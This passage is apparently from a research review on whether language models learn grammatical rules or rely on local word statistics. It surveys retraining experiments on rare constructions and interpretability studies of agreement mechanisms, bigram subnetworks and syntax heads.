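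| Limits on question words (islands) | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 72.2 / 76.2 | 82.9 / 78.5 | 61.4 / 72.0 |
| Reflexives | The boy said the girl likes herself / himself | 65.1 / 62.1 | 55.4 / 59.7 | 43.1 / 46.2 |
| "Wanna" | When / Who do you wanna laugh? | 84.9 / 75.2 | 63.6 / 71.7 | 74.6 / 5.8 |

Yang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from direct examples. But they removed such examples only for questions and reflexives, so the two training texts barely differ in their evidence about islands and "wanna". The transformer's scores on "wanna" still differ by almost 10 points between the two texts. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing questions made "wanna" relatively more common in the remaining questions, but removing 0.22% of sentences seems far too little to have that effect. A difference of this size may be random variation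 between training runs, in which case the 3-point difference for reflexives is not evidence of an effect.

The 5-gram model's fall from 74.6% to 5.8% on "wanna" is even harder to explain, because its perplexity was almost the same on the two texts (185.6 and 185.5). The 5.8% may belong to the 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues write that all models trained on Wikipedia do poorly on "wanna", yet their table lists 49.8% for that one. The 5-gram scores for text with direct examples are therefore unreliable, and the comparisons below use the filtered text where possible.

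### What the 5-gram models could already do

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence, because the transformers scored significantly above chance on all four constructions after training on only 10 million words. The 5-gram model also scored significantly above chance on three of them. It averaged 60.4%, close to the transformer's 63.6%, and scored higher than the transformer on yes/no questions (60.7% to 55.7%).

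The transformer's accuracy on yes/no questions didn't improve with more text and was 51.9% at 100 million words. Removing direct examples could not have done much harm, since the transformer had hardly learned the construction even with them.

The transformer scored higher than the 5-gram model on islands, but both models succeeded and failed on the same island types. The table gives their scores after training on 50 million words of filtered text.

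| Type of island | Example of an error | Transformer (%) | 5-gram (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct clause | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 91.3 | 82.0 |
| Clause with a question word or "whether" | What did the girl see whether he likes? | 83.7 | 75.0 |
| Relative clause | What did Ruth who helped like the girl? | 41.6 | 27.2 |

The first two errors contain unusual local sequences, such as "seeing" at the end of a question. The third ends in "like the girl", which is more familiar than the end of the correct version, "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" The shared pattern is only a resemblance, but it makes high scores on the first two types weak evidence of syntax. After training on 100 million words, the transformer reached 65.4% on the third type, while the 5-gram model stayed below chance at 36.2%. That improvement is better evidence that the transformer had learned something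 beyond short sequences.

The average score for reflexives combines two types of sentence, so it may not be the stronger evidence that the 5-gram model's below-chance score suggests. The transformer trained on 50 million filtered words was usually right when the correct answer matched the nearest noun, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", and it scored 79.9% on the group that includes these sentences. It scored 50.3% on the group that includes sentences like "The woman said that the man who helped the girl hurt himself", where the nearest noun is misleading.

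A linear rule that matches the reflexive to the nearest noun could produce both scores. That rule gives the right answer for some sentences in the second group, so it should get about half of the group right if the templates are equally common. Even GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 95.6% on the first group and only 59.4% on the second.

Models can fail on the "wanna" sentences when their training text lacks relevant examples. "Wanna" occurs in only 0.011% of the sentences in the largest Wikipedia text. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia chose the right sentence in 25.6% of pairs, compared with 77.7% for those trained on the speech-based text without direct examples. GPT-2, which also learned mainly from written text, scored 43.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia models relied on associations between question words and verbs.

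In another experiment, Yang and colleagues made small transformers favor nearby words at the start of training and gradually removed this preference. On average, these models did better than ordinary transformers on BLiMP and two similar benchmarks, though not consistently on PoSH-Bench. This is evidence against the idea, which the Bigram Hypothesis might suggest, that early dependence on neighboring words always causes lasting errors. Because these scores are averages, the models could still have lasting errors in constructions where word pairs are misleading.

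### "A beautiful five days"

A rare type of phrase allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can remove almost every example without changing much else. English normally puts a number before an adjective and does not use "a" with a plural noun, but it allows "a beautiful five days". In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 such phrases in BabyLM's 100 million words, about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained some transformers on the full text and others on a version without these phrases.

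The test compares a correct phrase with four altered versions:

- a five beautiful days
- beautiful five days
- a five days
- a beautiful days

A model passes an item only if the correct phrase has a higher SLOR than all four incorrect versions. SLOR is the score that corrects for length and word frequency. Misra and Mahowald used 2,027 items that people had rated as clearly acceptable, none of which occurred in the training text.

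| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, full text | about 70 |
| Transformer, phrases removed | 47 |
| Bigram and 4-gram models, full text | 0 |

The reported chance level of 6.25% would be right if the four comparisons were independent coin tosses, but all four involve the same correct phrase. A model that scored the five phrases at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time. A score of 47% is still well above that.

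The difference between 70% and 47% shows that direct examples help. The 47% that remains must come from other sentences. To find out which ones, Misra and Mahowald removed further material along with the phrases themselves and trained new models:

- Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference.
- Removing phrases like "a few days", or sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", made the models' scores for the correct phrases clearly lower. In both, English treats a plural quantity as a single unit.
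- Making adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" and "an" also lowered the scores. In the original text, adjectives are about 15 times as common there.

Removed sentences were replaced with extra copies of others, so that every model was trained on the same amount of text. Removing a large random set of sentences had a smaller effect, so the loss of material alone does not explain the results.

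The last of these changes comes close to the definition of reliance, because it altered the frequency of a word sequence and the models' scores changed as a result. A 4-gram model's scores also fell, as expected, since it can count what follows "a". Removing "a few days" and similar phrases had little effect on the 4-gram model, so exact sequences of up to four words cannot explain why the removal affected the transformers. The transformers learned from both local statistics and a more general pattern.

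That more general pattern need not be hierarchical. It could be a sequence with gaps, like the rules with wildcards that Nguyen matched to transformers. An example is "a", then one or two words, then a plural noun. The n-gram score of 0% is also less informative than it seems, because a model gets 0% if it always prefers just one of the four altered phrases, even if it is right in the other three comparisons.

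Misra and Mahowald tested whether a network would learn any word order equally well. They replaced the phrases in the training text with versions in an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text got 37% right when tested on the invented order, less than the 47% that a model got on the real phrases without having seen any in training. The rest of English evidently helps models learn the real phrases in a way it doesn't help with the invented ones.

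They also split the original examples into halves, one with more varied words than the other. Models trained on the more varied half generally gave higher scores to new phrases, except when only the numbers varied. A network trained on a pattern with many different words is apparently more likely to extend it.

### Word pairs that reveal the subject

Local or familiar word combinations, which this report has mostly treated as an alternative to learning the rule, might also help a network learn it. Hobbs and McCoy (2026, *Collocational bootstrapping*) propose that frequent combinations show a learner which words belong together. In "the dog on the couch barks", "dog" is a more likely partner for "barks" than "couch" is. From many such cases, a learner could work out where the subject stands and apply the rule to new words.

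They tested this with an artificial language of 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each with a singular and a plural form. Its sentences could have a prepositional phrase before the subject, after it, or in both places, as in "by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings". The nouns in each training sentence were either all singular or all plural, so the text never showed whether a verb should agree with its subject, the first noun or the nearest noun. The networks received each word as a single unit, so they could not use endings such as "-s".

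The only thing that changed between the versions was how strongly each verb favored particular subjects. For each verb, the probability of its r-th most common subject was proportional to:

1 / r^α

When α is 0, a verb's 30 permitted subjects are equally common, each accounting for about 3% of its uses. The most common subject accounts for about 41% of a verb's uses when α is 1.4 and about 83% when α is 3. The other 10 nouns never occurred in the same sentence as that verb, so Hobbs and McCoy could use them to test new combinations.

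They trained small transformers on data with α between 0 and 3, and on an extreme version where each verb had a single subject. Every test sentence had three nouns, as in "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts". The table summarizes the results.

| Test sentences | Low α (varied subjects) | α about 1.4 | High α (predictable subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations, all nouns same number | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
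| New combinations, all nouns same number | high | high | poor |
| Familiar combinations, misleading nouns | poor | high | near 100% |
| New combinations, misleading nouns | poor | near 100% | poor |

When subjects varied, the networks learned which words are singular and plural but not which noun controls the verb. When subjects were highly predictable, they identified the right noun in familiar combinations but not in new ones. They learned both word number and a general rule for which noun controls the verb only when α was around 1.4.

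Because the kinds of sentence stayed the same, the change in word combinations must have caused the differences. The experiment shows that a network can use statistics about word combinations to learn a rule that works for words it has never seen together. A network that relies on familiar combinations at one stage of training may therefore still learn a more general rule later. This finding differs from the Bigram Hypothesis but is compatible with it, since the combinations were helpful in one case and misleading in the other.

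The networks may still have learned a rule simpler than syntax. In this language, the subject is the only noun phrase without "by" or "near" directly before it. A network could find the subject by checking for those prepositions, without grouping words into nested phrases. Ruling this out would require test sentences such as "the singer that the dancers by the swimmer praise sings".

Hobbs and McCoy then measured how predictable subjects are in speech to children. They analyzed 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from CHILDES, a large collection of conversations with children, and used the 100 most frequent verbs. The best-fitting α was 1.43, very close to the best value for the networks. It fell from 1.46 in speech to babies under one year to about 1.25 in speech to seven-year-olds.

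They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this match, and the two distributions may also differ in a way that α doesn't capture. In the artificial language, each verb had its own most common subject. The counts from CHILDES appear to include pronouns, and in speech to children, "you" or "I" is probably the most common subject of many verbs. Such a distribution can have the same α but give much less information about which noun belongs to which verb. Children and networks trained on speech to children also make attraction errors, so a favorable α isn't enough for them to master agreement.

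### Languages whose next word is harder to guess locally

If networks learn patterns between nearby words more easily than patterns between distant ones, a language should be harder to learn when its neighboring words are less informative. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) tested this by reordering English sentences and generating artificial languages.

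They measured local predictability with m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next word when only the previous m−1 words are known:

H(Y | C) = Σ Pr(c) × H(Y | C = c)

Y is the next word, and the sum covers every possible context c of m−1 words. For m = 3, this is the average uncertainty about the next word that remains under an ideal trigram model. Lower values mean nearby words predict the next word better.

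A language can have high local uncertainty without being less predictable overall. For example, suppose each sentence in two languages records two coin tosses, with each result written twice. The first language puts the copies next to each other, as in "heads heads tails tails". The second swaps the middle two words, which gives "heads tails heads tails". Both languages have four equally likely sentences, so each sentence has 2 bits of uncertainty. But for a model that knows only the previous word, the uncertainty about the next word in a sentence differs. In the first language, the next word matches the previous one in five cases out of six, which leaves about 0.65 bits of uncertainty. In the second, the previous word doesn't help predict the next, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.

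Someya and colleagues changed English in the same way. One method moves the words in odd-numbered positions to the front, so that "the keys to the cabinet are here" becomes "the to cabinet here keys the are". Others reverse the sentence or rearrange words within short windows. Every change is reversible and keeps the sentence the same length, so the total uncertainty stays the same, but the local uncertainty can change. They made 124 versions of a text of about 200,000 English sentences, including the original.

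Both LSTMs and transformers learned a version less well when its local entropy was higher. The same was true in the second experiment, which used randomly generated languages. Each came from a finite-state automaton, a device that moves between a fixed number of states and produces a symbol at each step. Someya and colleagues could calculate the true probabilities for these languages and compare the networks' predictions with them.

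The result helps explain why networks learn short n-grams before longer patterns. Natural languages tend to place closely related words near each other, so a preference for local information suits them. But rearranging a sentence changes its local entropy and also moves verbs away from their subjects and breaks up phrases, which could make learning harder for other reasons. The artificial languages avoid that problem, but finite-state automata generate them, and these cannot nest phrases to unlimited depth. The experiments show what networks learn easily but don't show which cue they use when local statistics and syntax conflict.

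### The missing experiment and the problem of size

None of these studies changed only the word pairs behind a typical attractor error, such as "cabinet is" in "The keys to the cabinet is". A researcher could take a hundred singular nouns and, for half of them, rewrite every phrase like "the cabinet is" as "the cabinet can be", since "can" is the same for singular and plural subjects. One network would train on this text, and a second would train on text with the same change for the other half. If each network made fewer errors after the nouns whose word pairs had changed, those pairs must have been causing some of the errors. Comparing each noun across the two networks would also remove differences in meaning between nouns.

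Such experiments need many training runs, which keeps the models small. Hobbs and McCoy trained 320 networks of about 1.6 million parameters each. Someya and colleagues needed over a thousand runs to cover 124 texts, two designs and five random starting points. Yang and colleagues' transformers had 30 or 111 million parameters. By comparison, the models in FreqBLiMP had up to 72 billion parameters and learned from far more text.

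Michaelov and colleagues found that small models stay closer to short n-grams than larger models do, so retraining experiments on small models may exaggerate how much larger ones rely on them. Larger models can also learn constructions that small ones miss. On PoSH-Bench's yes/no questions, transformers trained on 100 million words scored near chance, while GPT-2 scored 78.7%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored above 96% when Yang and colleagues asked it directly which sentence was grammatical. But a large model has also seen far more word sequences, so its score alone can't establish whether it learned a rule or had more examples to match.

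Influence functions estimate how a model's prediction would change if a particular training example had more or less weight. They don't require retraining the model for every change, so they can be used to study larger models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies them to grammatical generalization. The estimates are approximate, so the most important ones would still need to be checked by removing the examples and retraining the model.

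## What is found inside the network

Researchers can examine the numbers a trained model computes as it reads a sentence, which is useful because retraining a large model many times is too expensive. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes it through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token. N-gram statistics and grammatical structure could both contribute to that vector, so finding one does not rule out the other.

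### Reading the activity and changing it

A probe can detect information in a network's activity, but finding out whether the network uses that information requires a causal intervention, which means changing the activity.

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?*, used both methods on French participles like the one in "les offres que le directeur a acceptées". Their probes predicted from a single word's vector whether the participle would be singular or plural. For words between a noun like "offres" and the participle, their accuracy averaged 94.4%. They were almost perfectly accurate even when the word was an attractor.

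The three researchers then blocked the model's direct access to some of these words when it processed the participle's position. Without blocking, the model chose the right participle in 71.4% of sentences with two attractors. Blocking the noun and "que" lowered this to 27.2%. Blocking all the other words in that stretch except the one just before the participle lowered it only to 68.3%. So although the other words carried the information, the model's choice depended little on direct access to them.

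The information was also redundant. A probe restricted to 90 of the 768 numbers in each vector was right 90.1% of the time, and a probe that used only the remaining numbers was right 93.8% of the time. Deleting information from one place may therefore leave a prediction unchanged even if the model normally uses that information. An intervention can also make a model seem to use information that it doesn't, by disrupting the network so badly that all its predictions get worse. Researchers usually guard against this by making the same change to randomly chosen parts of the network.

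### Neurons that respond to particular words

Some neurons in the feed-forward layers behave like entries in an n-gram table. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Each feed-forward neuron in these models is either off or on. When on, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the token's vector.

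Researchers recorded which neurons turned on over more than 5 million tokens of text. They called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and if it turned on at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens occurred. The preceding words make almost no difference to whether such a neuron turns on. One in the largest model turns on for "weather" and makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely to come next. Another turns on for "title" and makes "holder" more likely. Most token detectors also make the word that triggered them less likely to come next.

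The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, which together cover more than 10,000 tokens. Most are in the first half of the network, and larger models have more of them. Voita and colleagues found similar neurons for sequences of two and three tokens, with an even bigger difference between large and small models. This fits the finding that larger models' predictions follow longer n-grams.

However, they observed the neurons without switching any off, and later layers can reverse what an early neuron adds. None of their printed examples shows a neuron that affects a verb's number, either. A neuron that turned on for "cabinet" and favored "is" over "are" would be much better evidence that n-gram neurons cause agreement errors.

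### A small set of weights that predicts from word pairs

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters for the smallest set of parameters that can predict the next token from the current one alone. Such a set, called a bigram subnetwork, gives roughly bigram predictions when all other parameters are set to zero.

To find one, they left the trained parameters unchanged and gave each a second number, its mask value, between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each parameter by its mask value. Training adjusts only the mask values, to minimize:

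loss = distance from bigram predictions + λ × average mask value

The distance is the cross-entropy between the bigram probabilities and the masked model's probabilities. The second term penalizes keeping parameters, so a higher λ gives a smaller subnetwork. Training gradually pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, until each parameter is removed or kept. The procedure keeps all the embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors and back.

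The table shows how closely each model's surprisals correlate with bigram surprisals, before and after this procedure.

| Model | Whole model | Best bigram subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.632 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

The correlation stopped improving once the subnetworks reached about 10 million parameters, whatever the size of the full model. Much smaller subnetworks came close to the same correlation. In the largest Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959. More of this subnetwork's parameters were in the first feed-forward layer than in any other part of the network.

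A model can still contain these subnetworks after its own predictions have stopped resembling those of a bigram model. In the largest Pythia model, the subnetworks reproduced bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions had been closest to bigram predictions.

Finding such a subnetwork is weak evidence by itself, because the procedure searches for parameters that produce bigram predictions. It also found such subnetworks in untrained networks, though with lower correlations. Removing the subnetwork from a trained model gives stronger evidence. The model then just repeated one frequent token, whereas removing an equally large random set of parameters from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

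Chang and Bergen conclude that the subnetwork is essential for reasonable predictions. They suggest that it helps the first layer turn a representation of the current token into one of the next token. But removing it damages the model too broadly to show how much bigram statistics affect grammar. If the removal had deleted only those statistics, the model should still have been able to use "keys" to predict "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". Instead, the model could only repeat one token, so it could not be tested on agreement.

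### Swapping the subject's number

Research on grammatical machinery began with agreement. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, by Matthew Finlayson, Aaron Mueller and colleagues, measured how much individual neurons contribute to the choice of verb. For a given sentence beginning, let y be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. The researchers ran the model on "The author" and on "The authors", then ran it on "The author" again with one neuron set to the value it had for "The authors". The neuron's indirect effect is:

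indirect effect = (y with the neuron changed / y without the change) − 1

For example, if y rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the effect is 0.2. The words stay the same, so the neuron must have caused the change.

In GPT-2, the effects followed two patterns. When the subject came directly before the verb, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything separated the subject and verb, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL, a similar model, showed the same two patterns. XLNet, which learns to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders, showed only one.

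When the subject and verb are adjacent, changing the subject's number also changes the word before the verb, so the experiment cannot establish that the first pattern reflects a bigram mechanism and the second reflects grammar.

Sentences with an adverb between the subject and verb are a better test of whether a model relies on bigrams. A bigram model would predict the verb from "gently" alone, so it would be as likely to choose "admire" after "The kid gently" as after "The kids gently". GPT-2's preference for the correct verb was stronger with an adverb than without one. Bigram statistics cannot explain this, but a rule of matching the verb to the most recent noun could.

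Attractors weakened the preference. The effect also involved more neurons in the larger versions of GPT-2, so changing one neuron at a time is less informative in large models.

### Units that several kinds of agreement share

Kryvosheieva and colleagues examined seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A unit here is one of the numbers in the vectors that the layers produce. When they repeated the search separately on each half of a set, 63% to 95% of the units were the same, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

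They then set these units to zero and tested the models on sentences they had not used in the search. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 and 12.7 in Mistral to 0.8 in DeepSeek. The units clearly matter in Gemma 3 and Mistral, but there is little sign that they do in DeepSeek.

Different kinds of agreement shared many of these units.

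| Units for | Shared within the same kind of agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9 |
| Subject and verb | 40.3 |
| Reflexives | 23.1 |

The overlap between two of these kinds of agreement was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other constructions. The researchers conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside the models.

Local word statistics could account for some of the overlap. The overlap is highest for agreement between determiners and nouns, where a familiar word pair such as "that chair" is enough to find the right answer. Units that respond to any unusual word pair would also turn up in searches for several kinds of agreement.

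A control experiment partly addresses this. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd but still grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, not far below the lowest overlap between the units for two kinds of agreement. So some of the agreement units seem to respond to unexpected words in general. A better control would match the two sentences in each pair for bigram frequency.

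The researchers call their analysis of shared units mainly correlational. They removed the units for each BLiMP set and tested that same set. To show that the shared units do the same job in different constructions, they would need to remove the units for determiners and nouns, for example, and see whether accuracy on subject-verb agreement falls.

### Controlling agreement in one language with another

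An intervention that works across languages is harder to explain with stored word sequences. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters handle subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender, and questions with a missing object in up to 15 languages.

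They used a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the network's activity that controls one feature, such as number. Let b be the model's vector at some point in "The man near the cabinet", and s its vector at the same point in "The men near the cabinet". If a is a direction of length 1, the intervention replaces b with:

b + (s·a − b·a) a

This replaces b's value along the direction a with that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. For example, if b is (1, 3), s is (−1, 5) and a is (1, 0), the new vector is (−1, 3). The method adjusts a until the change makes the model switch from "is" to "are".

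The researchers applied directions found in one language to other languages. For instance, a direction found with English sentences could change the verb in Italian. The effect was stronger between languages with more similar syntax. It was not consistently stronger within a language family, and the amount of training text in a language did not clearly predict it.

Two controls tested whether the interventions were specific. In the random-label control, the researchers kept the same sentence beginnings but measured the probabilities of unrelated, ungrammatical words such as "dog" and "run" instead of "is" and "are". The other control applied each direction to a different construction, for example the verb-number direction to pronoun gender. The effects across languages were significantly larger than in either control, so the interventions did more than disturb predictions in general.

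The method can also find directions that work only for the words used to train it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) found that the method's results changed considerably when the test used a new vocabulary. Boguraev and colleagues therefore repeated their test with new answer words for two of the three constructions, and transfer between languages generally remained above the controls.

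This is good evidence that the models use a more general representation of number than n-grams. English word sequences cannot determine the form of an Italian verb, and the two words before the verb are the same for "man" and "men". But the subject is always the first noun in the agreement sentences, so the models could have set this number feature with a linear rule, such as copying the number of the first noun. The researchers also trained the interventions only on sentences the models got right, so we can conclude little from them about sentences where local statistics might outweigh this feature.

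### Machinery that depends on the construction

Not every construction has a mechanism this general. Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching, which copies a network's activity on one sentence into its processing of another and requires no training. They tested seven constructions with a gap, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "liked" has no object after it because "who" fills that role. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, a few attention heads in the middle layers carried the information from "who" to the verb in all seven. Strengthening the parts they identified improved the models' scores on grammar tests.

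They found no such shared mechanism for negative polarity items like "any" and "ever". The parts of the network that mattered varied among the eight constructions they tested, such as questions, conditionals and sentences with "no" or "only". They suggest that this is because these words depend on meaning as well as syntax. Separate associations between words, such as "no" and "any", would also produce this variation, but the experiment did not test for them.

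Grammatical mechanisms can also depend on particular words. English speakers find "I know what he looked down and saw" much better than "I know what he hates art and loves", although both move "what" out of a phrase joined by "and". Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, found that both kinds of sentence engage the mechanism the model uses for ordinary questions, but that the model blocks it more or less strongly depending on the words. A prediction that depends on specific words is therefore not always a sign that n-grams have replaced grammar.

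### A signal of grammaticality

A model might also represent whether a sentence is grammatical, separately from how probable it is. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, as in "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come."

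In six models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, this probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in English benchmarks better than the models' own probabilities did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with sentence probability (0.09 to 0.47 across models and benchmarks). A probe trained on English also generally beat probability in six other languages.

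Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. The probe classifies a new sentence by which way its vector points along that direction. With a direction derived from the LI-Adger sentences, the probe worked on 13% of BLiMP's sets in the smallest Pythia model and 94% in the largest Qwen3 model. A probe counted as working only if it was at least 5 points more accurate than one trained on shuffled labels, so it could still make many errors.

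They also trained the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If it had been detecting probability, it should then have failed on new sentences, but its average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

Both studies show that the signal differs from the probability of the whole sentence, but it could still reflect local word statistics. Shuffling words creates unlikely word pairs, and a probe could learn to detect them. One unlikely pair may have little effect on the average probability of a long sentence, so the probe's scores would correlate only weakly with that average. Li and Kim's training sentences could have the same problem, because an ungrammatical sentence can be probable overall and still contain an unlikely word pair. A stricter test would use only sentence pairs in which the ungrammatical sentence contains the more familiar word sequences.

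Neither study showed that the signal affects predictions, because both read it from the models' activity without changing it. Li and Kim leave causal tests to future work and note that grammatical information inside a model may not reach its output probabilities. Researchers could test this by changing a model's activity along the grammaticality direction and measuring whether its preference for grammatical words changes.

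### Which machinery decides a prediction

The same model can contain both n-gram and syntactic mechanisms. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has a bigram subnetwork, mostly in its feed-forward layers, and attention heads that link question words to gaps. GPT-2 has a bigram subnetwork and neurons that affect agreement. These findings leave open how much each mechanism contributes for any particular sentence.

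As a simplified picture, suppose the two contributions add up:

log (P(are) / P(is)) = contribution of the subject + contribution of nearby words

In an invented example, the subject of "the keys to the cabinet" contributes 5 to the log-odds of "are" over "is", and the nearby words contribute −3. The total is 2, which makes "are" about seven times as probable as "is". The model predicts the right verb, but local statistics have made that verb less probable. If the subject contributed only 2, the total would be −1 and the model would predict "is". In a real network, later layers also transform what earlier layers add, so the contributions cannot simply be added up.

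*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) comes closest to testing syntax directly against n-gram statistics. GPT-2 has four attention heads that usually give the most weight to the subject when the model processes a verb. Timkey and Linzen forced all four to attend only to another noun. In "The flower by the bed is", for example, the heads could attend only to "bed". They then compared the probabilities of "blooming", which fits the flower, and "made", which fits the bed.

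Their score places the model's preference on a scale set by two simpler sentences:

score = (p − p_bed) / (p_flower − p_bed)

Here p is the probability of "blooming" when the only choices are "blooming" and "made", and p_bed and p_flower are the same probability after "The bed is" and "The flower is". For example, p = 0.85, p_bed = 0.1 and p_flower = 0.9 give a score of 0.94. A score near 1 means the model treats the flower as the subject, and a score near 0 means it treats the bed as the subject.

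GPT-2's average score over about 48 sentences was 0.94 before the intervention. A trigram model would score 0, because it predicts from only the last two words, which are "bed is" in both "The flower by the bed is" and "The bed is". So GPT-2 was not simply following the nearest words. After the intervention, its score fell to 0.72, which means its predictions still followed the subject much more closely than the other noun.

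Forcing four random heads to do the same had almost as much effect. The difference between the subject heads and random heads was not statistically significant by the score above, but it was significant on a second measure that covered all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject also reaches the prediction by other routes, or that these heads mattered more earlier in training. Attention patterns alone may therefore be an unreliable way to identify which parts of a network handle grammar.

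They did not change any n-gram mechanisms, however, and no published study appears to have manipulated both n-gram and syntactic mechanisms on the same sentence. Such a study could replace "cabinet" with many other singular nouns. Replacing the model's internal representation of "keys" as plural with its representation of "key" as singular would measure the subject's contribution. Slightly weakening the bigram subnetwork, instead of removing it, might measure the contribution of nearby words without destroying the model's other abilities. If the model were relying on local statistics, this weakening should improve agreement most after nouns that "is" often follows in the training text.

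Some new models would make this easier because they have a separate memory for n-grams. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) reports that adding explicit n-gram representations to a transformer improves its predictions. In *Lngram* (2026), a gate controls how much the memory contributes, and it opens most at the ends of fixed phrases. Researchers could close such a gate just before the verb and see whether the model makes fewer errors after attractors. But the rest of the network would have learned to work alongside the memory, so it might rely less on local statistics than an ordinary transformer.
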